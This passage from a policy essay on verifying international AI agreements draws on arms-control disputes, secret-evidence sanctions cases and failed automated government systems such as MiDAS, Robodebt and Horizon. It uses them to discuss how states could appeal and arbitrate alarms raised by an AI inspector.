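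Earlier disclosure would therefore probably have ended the flat denials sooner and might have brought the allies together before the missile was deployed. It would have been much less likely to bring Russia back into compliance. Podvig's proposal of January 2019 would have revealed less than releasing flight data, since Russia already had the coordinates of the site, but by then both governments were preparing to leave the treaty.

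### Uranium particles in Iran

The accusations against Iran began in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work, which IAEA inspectors then investigated (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

In 2003 the inspectors wiped surfaces at Iranian sites with cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories. A laboratory can find a uranium particle a few thousandths of a millimeter wide and measure its share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, and most power reactors use fuel with less than 5 percent. Some of the particles on the cloths were highly enriched, meaning they contained more than 20 percent. Iran had declared no such material, so the particles suggested that it might be secretly making material for a bomb.

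Iran answered that the particles had arrived on imported parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran had earlier told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges on its own, so to answer the more serious charge it had to admit to purchases it had hidden.

Iran's explanation, that imported centrifuge parts had carried the particles into the country, could be tested without relying on its word. If it was true, similar parts from the same source should have particles with the same mixture of uranium isotopes. The parts had come through the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program. Pakistan did not open its own enrichment plants to the inspectors, but in 2005 it sent them centrifuge components for comparison. That September the IAEA reported that the results tended to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched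 particles came from, though the agency could not explain all of them.

The comparison largely removed one charge but did not clear Iran of concealing nuclear work. In the same month, the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. The board later reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. An AI inspector's alarm could have a similarly mixed result if the flagged program turned out to be permitted but the investigation uncovered something else the state had failed to declare.

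### Documents that the IAEA could not hand over

The IAEA had its own samples of the particles, but it depended on governments for its next evidence. Baker notes that the agency receives voluntary tips from national intelligence services when it looks for undeclared nuclear work. In 2005 the United States showed it documents that appeared to come from an Iranian weapons program and described tests of high explosives and changes to a missile's nose that would let it carry a nuclear warhead. The IAEA called this work the "alleged studies".

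In August 2007 Iran agreed to give the IAEA its assessment of the allegations after receiving the related documents. The agency could not fully meet that condition. It reported in May 2008 that it held much of the information only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Inspectors could show Iranian officials some of the material and ask about it, but the officials could not take all of it away to examine. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it had to answer accusations it could not study.

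Copies of the documents would have helped Iran if it was innocent, because its experts could have checked names, dates and letterheads against real files. They could also have helped Iran find out who had leaked the documents if the accusation was true. The governments that supplied the documents decided whether to share copies, but the IAEA had to defend the accusation. The agency gathered more material from other states and from its own work, and published a detailed account in November 2011.

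The dispute ended as part of the nuclear deal that Iran and six powers agreed on in July 2015. The IAEA's final assessment that December concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued later. The IAEA's board then closed the investigation, although Iran still denied having had a weapons program.

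### An earthquake that looked like a nuclear test

On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American officials suspected a secret test. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before, and American intelligence had seen activity at the site. The satellite evidence was secret. Russia said the event was an earthquake.

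Neither side controlled the seismic evidence. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, with James McKeon) contrasts the intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty with the test ban's monitoring network, which works entirely from a distance. Many research stations also share their recordings openly, so seismologists outside government could use stations in northern Europe to locate the event.

An earthquake or explosion sends out fast pressure waves, called P waves, and slower shear waves, called S waves. The gap between their arrivals, Δ*t*, gives the distance *D* to the source:

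*D* = Δ*t* × *v*ₚ*v*ₛ / (*v*ₚ − *v*ₛ)

If P waves travel at 8 kilometers a second and S waves at 4.5, each second between their arrivals at a station adds about ten kilometers to the distance from the source. The delay at one station places the source on a circle around that station, and the circles from several stations cross near the source. The 1997 event was under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometers from the test site. An error of a second or two in reading the arrivals could not account for that distance.

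The recordings also resembled those of an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and tends to produce strong P waves, while an earthquake slides rock along a fault and produces relatively strong S waves. In November 1997 a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA concluded that the event had not been a nuclear test, and the United States dropped the suspicion.

The clearance covered only this event. Seismic data cannot prove that nothing happened at the test site, because a very small experiment might not register. But they were enough to settle this accusation in less than three months, without Russia opening the site or the United States publishing its satellite pictures.

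### Which secrets were at stake, and who else had evidence

| Accusation | Secret that limited disclosure | Evidence held by others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9M729 missile | How the United States tracked and identified the missile | Dutch intelligence, also unpublished | The treaty ended with the facts in dispute |
| Uranium particles | Iran's purchases and Pakistan's centrifuge program | The IAEA's samples and Pakistan's parts | A laboratory comparison explained most particles |
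| "Alleged studies" documents | Where the documents came from | Information from other states and the IAEA's own work | The IAEA's board closed the investigation after a political deal |
| Event near Novaya Zemlya | American intelligence on the test site | Recordings from open seismic stations | The United States dropped the suspicion |

The amount of detail the accuser released does not explain these outcomes. The United States eventually published the missile's name, its test history and how Russia had disguised the tests, yet the dispute remained open. In 1997 it kept its satellite evidence secret, but the matter could still be resolved because the decisive evidence was public. The particle case shows that a fair test need not reveal a secret if someone can supply a sample for comparison without opening a whole facility.

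Some of the questions were also easier to answer than others. An earthquake can be located by measurement, but identifying a weapons program from documents requires judgment. Four accusations are too few to separate the effect of this difference from that of independent evidence. The "alleged studies" case suggests that an international body adds little independence at first if its evidence comes from the accuser and it is not allowed to share that evidence.

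An inspecting party that relies on a verdict-only AI inspector would be in a weaker position than the United States was over the 9M729 missile. The United States held the proof behind its accusation and could have published it by giving up some of its secrets. The inspecting party would hold only a verdict and some hashes, so it would have nothing more to release even if it were willing to reveal all its own secrets.

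Secret computing also leaves less evidence for outsiders to find. They may be able to see a data center's power use and chip purchases, but they cannot tell from these what a particular program did. Computing has no natural counterpart to the open seismic stations. The nearest substitute would be the third computer Cankaya recommends, if the neutral party that trusts it also kept its own copy of the hashes.

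An accusation from an AI inspector would be easier to test than these in two respects. Iran could call the "alleged studies" documents forgeries, and American intelligence could suspect that Russia had displayed the wrong missile. Cryptographic commitments prevent the accuser from inventing a record and the accused from replacing one. If the design identifies the flagged hashes, the accused also learns at once which records are in question, whereas the public waited more than three years to learn the name of Russia's missile.

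The inspecting party could not persuade its allies the way Washington did, by showing them the intelligence in private, because it would have only a one-word verdict to show them. An ally that wanted to confirm the breach for itself, as the Dutch government said it had done, would need its own trusted computer inside the sealed environment, and the accused would have to agree to that before the first alarm.

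## Who hears an appeal and what the accused may see

No judge ruled on the 9M729 missile, the documents about Iran or the event near Novaya Zemlya. Courts have more experience with cases, mostly about terrorism, in which governments restrict or punish individuals on secret evidence. Those rulings are a useful guide to what an appeal against a verdict-only inspector would need.

The accused needs notice of the charge and enough detail to answer it. Someone independent has to see all the evidence, including the parts the accused may not see. The parties also have to settle who must prove what (the burden of proof) and how convincing the proof must be (the standard of proof).

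The courts' rules for terrorism cases need some adapting for an AI inspector's alarm, because the government holds the secret evidence in those cases, whereas the accused holds most of it after an alarm.

### Sanctions based on undisclosed intelligence

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, at the request of the United States. The European Union then froze his assets without telling him why. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze because he had had no chance to defend himself, according to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial*. The court left the freeze in force for three months to let the EU correct the procedure. The UN committee then allowed the EU to send Kadi a summary of its reasons for listing him, and the EU kept his assets frozen.

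Kadi sued again. The EU's institutions and several of its governments argued that judges should look only for obvious errors. In July 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that the accuser must show that its reasons are well founded, and that the accused does not have to disprove them. Judges can ask for the evidence, and the accuser cannot refuse on grounds of secrecy. The accuser need not hand over everything, only enough to support its reasons. If it hands over nothing, the judges ignore any reason that the material they do have does not support.

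The accused may still not see the evidence. If the judges agree that it must stay secret, they can consider giving the accused a summary. They also decide whether to give the evidence less weight because the accused could not answer it. If they see no need for secrecy, the accuser has to disclose the evidence or do without it.

European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) recounts how the judges went through each reason and Kadi's reply to it. According to *Commission v. Kadi*, a note on the case, most of the reasons were specific enough for him to answer, but the EU produced no evidence for them once he had denied them. The European Commission, which had issued the regulation, had received only the summary, and Kadi won. An inspecting party that holds only a verdict and some hashes would be in much the same position as the Commission.

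Kadi's case ended nearly 12 years after he was first listed. The UN had lifted its own sanctions on him by then, according to a news article quoted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2013).

The Court also held that a single well-supported reason can justify a listing even if all the others fail. This rule would be risky with an AI inspector that flags 12 records at once. If an arbiter wrongly upholds 5 percent of false flags, and its errors are independent, an innocent state has a 46 percent chance of losing on at least one record. If the arbiter considers only the three flags the inspector was most confident in, the chance falls to 14 percent.

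### A reviewer who can only recommend

In 2009 the Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson for people on the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the person who wants to come off the list, and sends the sanctions committee a report with a recommendation. By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process and granted 71 of the requests (Malanjum 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). This success rate of about 70 percent is not an error rate for the whole list, because people with a good case are more likely to apply, and someone who supported al-Qaeda in 2001 may have stopped since.

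The committee used to remove a name only if all its members agreed, so one government could block a removal. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless the members agree to reject it or the case goes to the Security Council.

Kadi argued that review by the UN Ombudsperson was still not a real appeal. The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to cooperate, and any committee member can send a case to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The person on the list does not see the evidence against them. The Court of Justice agreed that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

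By September 2024 the office had 22 arrangements for access to classified information, but in the two cases completed in the previous six months, seven governments did not respond to it. Malanjum wants governments to sign such arrangements before a case begins, because strict deadlines leave little time to negotiate afterward. This advice applies even more to an AI agreement, where the accused controls the records.

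### Telling the accused the substance of the case

A British law of 2005 allowed a minister to impose a control order on anyone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The strictest orders came close to house arrest. Judges reviewed the orders partly in hearings closed to the suspect and the suspect's own lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with access to the secret evidence, represented the suspect there.

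Special advocates could talk freely with the suspect until they saw the secret material, after which they needed the court's permission. If the evidence placed the suspect at a meeting, the advocate could not simply ask where the suspect had been that day. The advocate could question a source's reliability, point out contradictions and suggest innocent explanations, but could not supply facts that only the suspect knew.

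A suspect known as AF had been under a control order since May 2006. A judge found that the essential case against him lay in the secret material and that he did not know what that case was, but still thought the procedure protected him sufficiently. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) that it did not. This was AF's eighth substantial hearing.

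The judges followed a European Court of Human Rights ruling from a few months earlier. Suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions, though the details and sources of the evidence may stay secret. If the open part of the case contains only general assertions and the decision depends on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair, however strong that evidence is.

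The European court gave the example of an allegation that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. The suspect can offer an alibi without knowing who reported the visit. The word "breach" alone is a general assertion by this test. The statement "These 12 records from the first week of March break the rule on declaring training runs" is much closer to the court's example, because the accused state can look up the jobs and explain them. Naming the broken rule from an agreed list of eight would take only three bits and reveal little about how the inspector works.

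The judges disagreed about whether the suspect must hear the case when the secret evidence seems overwhelming. An appeal judge, Stephen Sedley, had warned that it is "seductively easy" to think a case has no answer after hearing only one side. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion in the House of Lords, thought judges could sometimes be sure that a case had no answer, but he saw good reasons to require disclosure every time. The government had to show only reasonable suspicion, which can rest on facts that an innocent person could explain. Suspects and their families will also resent an unexplained penalty, and the public needs to see that justice is done.

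Lord Hoffmann thought the European court's ruling was wrong and accepted the result only because Britain was bound by it. He argued that evidence which looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, and that no procedure can remove all risk of error. His argument is weak for AI inspection, because fewer than one alarm in a hundred might be true without an independent recheck. The accused state's explanation would then often be the best evidence that an alarm is false.

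Under the British rules, a minister who would not disclose essential material could lose the right to rely on it. Baroness Hale had observed in an earlier case that authorities under such pressure often find they can disclose more than they first thought. An AI agreement could similarly require the inspecting party either to name the rule and the records behind an alarm or to withdraw it.

Special advocates would have a different job in an AI dispute. The accused can read its own records, so it needs an advocate only to examine the inspector's tests, while the inspecting party needs one who can read the records. Either advocate could be allowed to send the side they represent questions from a list agreed in advance. Choosing one of 64 questions would reveal at most six bits, and the advocate could get an answer that a British special advocate often could not.

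### Explaining a computer's decision

Unlike these cases, an Austrian case concerned a decision by a machine. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked how the firm had reached that result. The information it gave her, including her score, suggested that her credit was very good, according to the Austrian court's account in the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union.

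The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer had a right to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It could be useful to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

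If the firm thinks that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the customer may see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, expects further questions about when and how to consult the authorities, and more work for those authorities.

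An AI agreement could use the same procedure for detection methods. It could let an arbiter see the inspector's tests and reasoning and decide how much the accused needs to know, rather than declare the methods secret in every case. The arbiter should also check that the reasoning matches the verdict. The explanation given to the Austrian customer did not match, and some of the reasons in Rowstron's prototype were wrong even where a second system gave the same answer.

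Telling the accused state what would have changed the verdict is more dangerous. If it learned, for example, that the inspector would have passed a job with fewer than 5,000 chips, it would know which limit to stay under. Instead, the arbiter could alter the job and rerun the inspector inside the sealed evaluation environment. Suppose the inspector calls a weather simulation a breach, but changes its verdict when the arbiter alters only the job's name. Because an exact rerun always gives the same result, the name must have caused the change. Each experiment would release one bit of information. The arbiter should choose the alterations, since an accused state that chose them could learn where the inspector draws the line.

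### Who has to prove what

The European judges placed the burden of proof on the accuser, which claimed to have evidence. If an AI agreement copied this rule unchanged, a guilty state could win by keeping its records closed. It would be fairer for a party that withholds evidence without good reason to lose the point that the evidence concerns.

The burden of proof could then shift during an appeal. The inspecting party would first show that the agreed and tested version of the inspector raised the alarm and that the flagged hashes match the stored ones, and would identify the rule the records supposedly break. The accused would then have to produce the records inside the sealed environment and explain them, and the inspecting party would have to show that the explanation is wrong. If the arbiter was still undecided, the accused would win the appeal. This keeps the Court's principle that nobody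 has to prove a negative, but silence would still count against the accused.

### Four possible arbiters

A European court can order a government to either disclose its evidence or lose the case, because the government has accepted the court's authority. Rival states rarely accept a compulsory court for security disputes. The notes in If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI*, part of a draft AI treaty, borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They encourage the parties to take cases to the International Court of Justice where appropriate, and allow the treaty's council to raise serious violations with the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The International Court can hear a dispute between states only with their consent, and the United States and China can both veto action by the Security Council, so an AI agreement between them would need its own arbiter.

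**Joint commission.** Each side appoints half the members of a joint commission, and they see whatever the two governments agree to show them. In an AI dispute, this might be the flagged hashes, the accused's explanation and the results of reruns. A joint commission suits two-party treaties, which use the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. It can clear up mistakes quickly, but its members answer to their governments, so it is unlikely to find either government guilty. The commission for the INF Treaty never settled the missile dispute.

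**International secretariat.** Member states appoint the staff of an international secretariat, usually through a governing council. Under *Article X* of the same draft treaty, the secretariat would keep lists of state-approved inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They also point to a staffing problem, because inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A secretariat with weak technical staff could not judge whether an unusual program is a prototype of an automated researcher.

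The same analysis found that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, so it recommends that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. An AI inspector's alarm could be the trigger, but only if false alarms are rare, since a secretariat could not handle 100 a day.

A neutral state could act as judge or only as host. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes the host role. Both sides would check and monitor a data center in a neutral country, and nothing would normally enter or leave without the consent of both. Either side might keep the right to wipe or destroy its memory devices in an emergency. The host would gain little power over the parties, especially if several countries hosted such centers.

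But the accused would have to send its secrets abroad. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. If the neutral state were also the judge, it would need experts who can understand the records, and a large state might threaten it over trade or security.

The parties could instead send a mixed panel into the sealed environment, with some members chosen by each side and some neutral. Harack and colleagues suggest calling in human assessors when automated tests find a problem they cannot resolve. The inspected party would have to agree to what the assessors may see. The assessors would send out one bit for each judgment, perhaps with just a flag visible from far outside the building. People may add little when the evidence is a huge dataset, but they can judge the logic of a short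 plan for how a model will be used.

Since assessors will remember what they saw, they would face restrictions afterward. These might range from a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years to, in the most extreme cases, years of living in isolation. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors see the most sensitive material early in their service and do less sensitive work while the restrictions last.

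| Arbiter | Who appoints it | What it may see | If it deadlocks | Measures it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commission | Each side appoints half | What both governments agree to show | No finding, unless the agreement sets a default | Clarification and extra checks |
| International secretariat | Member states, through a council | Relevant records, under agreed limits | The council votes | Temporary restrictions and moderate penalties |
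| Neutral state | Both sides choose it | Nothing as host, the disputed records as judge | It can rule alone, if both sides accept its authority | Moderate penalties if it is the judge |
| Mixed panel | Each side, plus neutral members both accept | The records, and the inspector's tests if the agreement allows | The neutral members decide | The heaviest penalties |

Two rivals could combine these forms. A joint commission could deal with obvious mistakes, and a mixed panel could hear the few alarms that remain. A secretariat would be more useful in an agreement with many members. Harack and colleagues consider one most valuable for complicated arrangements among three or more states, but they take no position on whether AI verification needs one.

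### When the arbiter cannot decide

If a joint commission has an even number of members and no way to break a tie, the accused can block every finding against it. If the agreement instead treats an accusation as proved unless the commission rejects it, the accuser can block every acquittal. The UN's 60-day rule suggests a compromise in which the default depends on what is at stake. A request for more records could go ahead unless the members agree to stop it, while a penalty would require a majority in favor.

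On a mixed panel, one member from each side will often vote for their own government, which leaves a single neutral chair to decide alone. The panel is then right only as often as the chair. If each neutral member is right 90 percent of the time, a panel with three of them would be right about 97 percent of the time, provided their errors are independent. The partisan members can still help by making sure the neutral members hear every argument.

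A state could also stall by refusing to appoint its member or by rejecting every neutral candidate. As with a panel of AI models, the parties can prevent this by drawing members at random from a pool approved in advance. They would also need to say who fills a seat that stays empty for more than a few days.

### How much proof for how much punishment

The proof required should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the accused broke the rule, *H* the harm of imposing a measure on an innocent state, and *M* the harm of failing to impose it on a guilty one. Imposing the measure does less harm on average if (1 − *p*)*H* is smaller than *pM*, which means

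*p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*)

In AF's case, Lord Hoffmann cited the saying that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. He added that some people say a hundred, and that a system which freed a thousand might not protect the public. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula requires a 91 percent probability of guilt to convict. The required probability rises to 99 percent for a ratio of 100 and 99.9 percent for a ratio of 1,000.

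For an AI agreement, the ratios might look like this.

| Measure | *H* compared with *M* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling more records for a month | 1/20 | 5% |
| Pausing the suspected job | Equal | 50% |
| Withdrawing shared benefits, such as access to chips | 10 times | 91% |
| Ending the agreement | 100 times | 99% |

The ratios are illustrative, and rivals would probably argue over them, but they suggest which responses an alarm could justify. When fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true, an alarm does not justify even a month of extra sampling. If an independent recheck raises that share to 89 percent, the inspecting party could demand a pause but not withdraw benefits. If a judge then also rules "breach", the probability that the alarm is true rises to just under 99 percent, which would justify withdrawing benefits but not ending the agreement.

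These probabilities can't be calculated exactly, because nobody knows how often states cheat. The parties could instead agree on the kinds of evidence each measure requires. A pause might require an alarm and an independent recheck. Withdrawing benefits might also require a panel's ruling, and ending the agreement might require evidence from a different source, such as power records.

The parties should also judge a measure by its effects, not its name. The EU called its freeze on Kadi's assets preventive, but the Court of Justice pointed to the disruption of his life and the public suspicion that the long freeze had caused. A state could lose its lead if a "temporary" pause in AI training lasted for months. The pause could end automatically after a fixed number of days unless the arbiter has confirmed the breach, so that the accuser gains nothing by delaying the appeal.

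## Whether governments and the public accept accusations they cannot check

A ruling against a state has little effect unless governments and voters who never saw the evidence are willing to act on it. Several governments have accused their own citizens based on computer output, which officials and courts trusted too readily for years.

### Computers that accused the innocent

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud by comparing what people had reported when they claimed benefits with what their employers had reported. Employers report wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread those wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter. Someone who lost a job at the end of February and claimed benefits in March would then seem to have hidden wages in March.

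MiDAS sent its questions to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. Many people had stopped checking the account after finding work. The system treated a missed reply as fraud, and the agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

A state review later found that about 93 percent of some 22,000 fraud determinations made by the computer alone were wrong. A wider review in 2017 found that 85 percent of 40,195 computer-only determinations were wrong, as were 44 percent of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates does not measure how much the staff helped.

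The errors came out because lawyers saw the same pattern in client after client and sued in 2015. Michigan stopped making accusations by computer alone that year and agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

MiDAS shows the danger of counting silence against the accused, which an AI agreement might also do. This is fair only if the accused has certainly received the question and has had time to answer it. A government is easier to reach than a former claimant, but ten days could still be too short for it to explain an alarm about year-old records.

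Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar arithmetical mistake. From 2016 it compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with tax office records of their annual income. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while drawing benefits. The scheme could spread her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and count A$1,000 as income in each fortnight on benefits. She then had to disprove the resulting debt with old payslips, which many people no longer had.

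Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients never learned of the rulings. The scheme ran for two more years, until the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

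In an AI agreement, a secret appeal could hide the inspector's errors. An arbiter might clear a state because the inspector had mistaken a weather simulation for a violation, and the next state to run one would face the same false alarm. The parties could publish the type of mistake but not the record, and withdraw every other alarm based on that mistake.

### A presumption that the computer works

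The British Post Office's Horizon system recorded the accounts of local branches, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, mostly between 1999 and 2015, and the Post Office was the prosecutor in about 700 of those cases.

Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. One fault could record the same cash delivery several times, and at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, it turned an £8,000 delivery into a false shortfall of £24,000. The accused could not show that such shortfalls were false because the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that built Horizon, held the error logs and the detailed data. The Post Office also told many callers that nobody else was having problems, and it denied for years that Fujitsu staff could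 alter branch accounts remotely.

English law made the problem worse. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a machine works unless there is evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster therefore had to find a fault in a system that only the accuser could examine. Lee Castleton, who represented himself in a civil case over a shortfall of about £26,000, lost in 2007 and had to pay about £321,000 in costs.

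Journalists and a campaign by subpostmasters eventually brought the cases together. In 2019 a High Court judge found, in a claim by 555 subpostmasters, that early versions of the Post Office's Horizon software had been far from reliable. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024, and by June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. The legal presumption that computers work correctly still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change it.

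If an AI agreement presumed that its inspector was right, an accused state could defend itself better than a subpostmaster could, because it would hold the records and could hire experts. But it would have no other accused parties to compare its case with. The faults in MiDAS, Robodebt and Horizon became obvious only when many victims found that they had the same story. An agreement between two states might produce one disputed alarm in several years, which is too few to show a pattern, so the parties would have to test the inspector to find its faults.

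### What survey experiments find

People do not reject automated decisions outright. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, asked about 9,000 people to choose between two decision-makers for bank loans or pretrial release. The descriptions randomly varied whether each was a person or an algorithm and how often it made mistakes, including false positives. When performance was equal, respondents tended to favor people. This preference came from respondents who expected people to perform better in real life, while a separate group preferred algorithms because they expected algorithms to perform better. Both groups wanted much the same performance from a decision-maker.

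Bansak and Paulson told their respondents the error rates. An inspecting party and an accused state would disagree about an inspector's error rates, so the experiment suggests they would also disagree about the inspector, even if they agreed on how many false alarms are acceptable.

Explaining a decision raised trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection did in Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), which presented people with a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. This agrees with the European ruling that handing over an algorithm does not count as explaining it. But the effects were not consistent between the two cases, so they may not carry over to an accusation of breaking a treaty.

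In a smaller field experiment, *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), 103 students in an online course received grades that an algorithm had adjusted. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were given an explanation of the procedure. When the explanation added details such as the raw grades, their trust fell again. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally with or without an explanation. If governments react similarly, the reasons behind a verdict matter most to the accused.

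The evidence on appeals is mixed. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) had people choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal against automated decisions on social media, but users who could appeal found the decisions no fairer or more trustworthy than users who could not. Many used their appeals to object to automated moderation itself. People who say they want an appeal may therefore still distrust the system after getting one, especially if they never accepted the rule.

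Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people considered human judges fairer than AI ones. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret, and in some comparisons it disappeared. The advantage of human judges had more to do with how accurate and thorough people thought they were than with their warmth.

The largest effect came from giving people some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants earned money for predicting students' test scores and could choose to rely on a statistical model. About three-quarters chose the model when they could adjust each forecast slightly, compared with about a third when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. An AI agreement could not let the accused adjust a verdict, but it could let each side approve the rule, choose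 some of the test cases and add its own explanation to the record.

Most of these studies measured the opinions of individuals with little or nothing at stake. A government that could lose access to chips will judge an accusation partly by its consequences.

### Governments that cannot show what they know

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied governments that cannot publish their intelligence about a violation without exposing its source. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) they argue that an international organization can help if it can use the evidence while keeping it secret.

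One study examined what happened after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) strengthened its protection of intelligence in the 1990s. New data on what governments shared with the agency, together with an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation, showed that governments then shared more and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The Cold War also ended around that time, which makes it difficult to separate the causes. According to the study, the arrangement also gives influence to the states with the most intelligence, because they choose what to share.

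In a closed meeting in February 1993, the United States showed the IAEA's governing board satellite photographs of North Korean sites. The photographs persuaded the board, which demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations can also weaken an agreement, because members who learn that cheating is common may decide to cheat too. A government may therefore keep quiet about a breach to protect the agreement. An inspecting party that uses an AI inspector could have the same motive to withhold an alarm, which is one reason to send every alarm to both sides at once.

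The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 did lasting damage to the credibility of accusations based on secret evidence. On February 5, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted to lying. Germany had not let American intelligence question him freely. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and in 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about such weapons.

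The IAEA quickly discredited the one piece of evidence that outsiders could examine. The United States had given the agency letters that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts compared them with genuine documents and found crude mistakes, including the signature of a minister who had left office years before. On March 7, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the agency told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic.

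Distrust can outlast the government that caused it. In August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and Britain's intelligence chiefs blamed the Syrian government. Prime Minister David Cameron told the House of Commons that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and members voted 285 to 272 against military action. Many opponents had other reasons, including doubts about whether strikes would work. Within weeks UN inspectors confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin, but they had no mandate to say who had used it.

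A more accurate inspector does little to fix this. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state is cheating, and a probability *t* that its accuser reports the inspector's verdicts honestly. An honest accuser announces a breach with probability *d* if there is one and *a* if there is none. A dishonest accuser announces one with probability *u* whatever the truth. The announcement multiplies the odds of guilt by

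[*td* + (1 − *t*)*u*] / [*ta* + (1 − *t*)*u*]

With *d* = 0.9, *a* = 0.01 and *u* = 0.5, observers who trust the accuser to different degrees reach the following conclusions. The last column assumes the inspector never makes a mistake.

| Trust in the accuser | Chance of guilt after the accusation | The same, with a perfect inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 100% |
| 95% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 46% | 50% |
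| 50% | 23% | 25% |

An observer who thinks the accuser is as likely to be dishonest as honest barely reacts to the accusation, and making the inspector perfect adds only two percentage points. Making it impossible for the accuser to invent a verdict would help far more. Cankaya's two computers, which must agree before an alarm leaves the sealed environment, would give that assurance to experts who understand the design, but the public would have to take the experts' word for it.

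### A conclusion with most of its evidence blacked out

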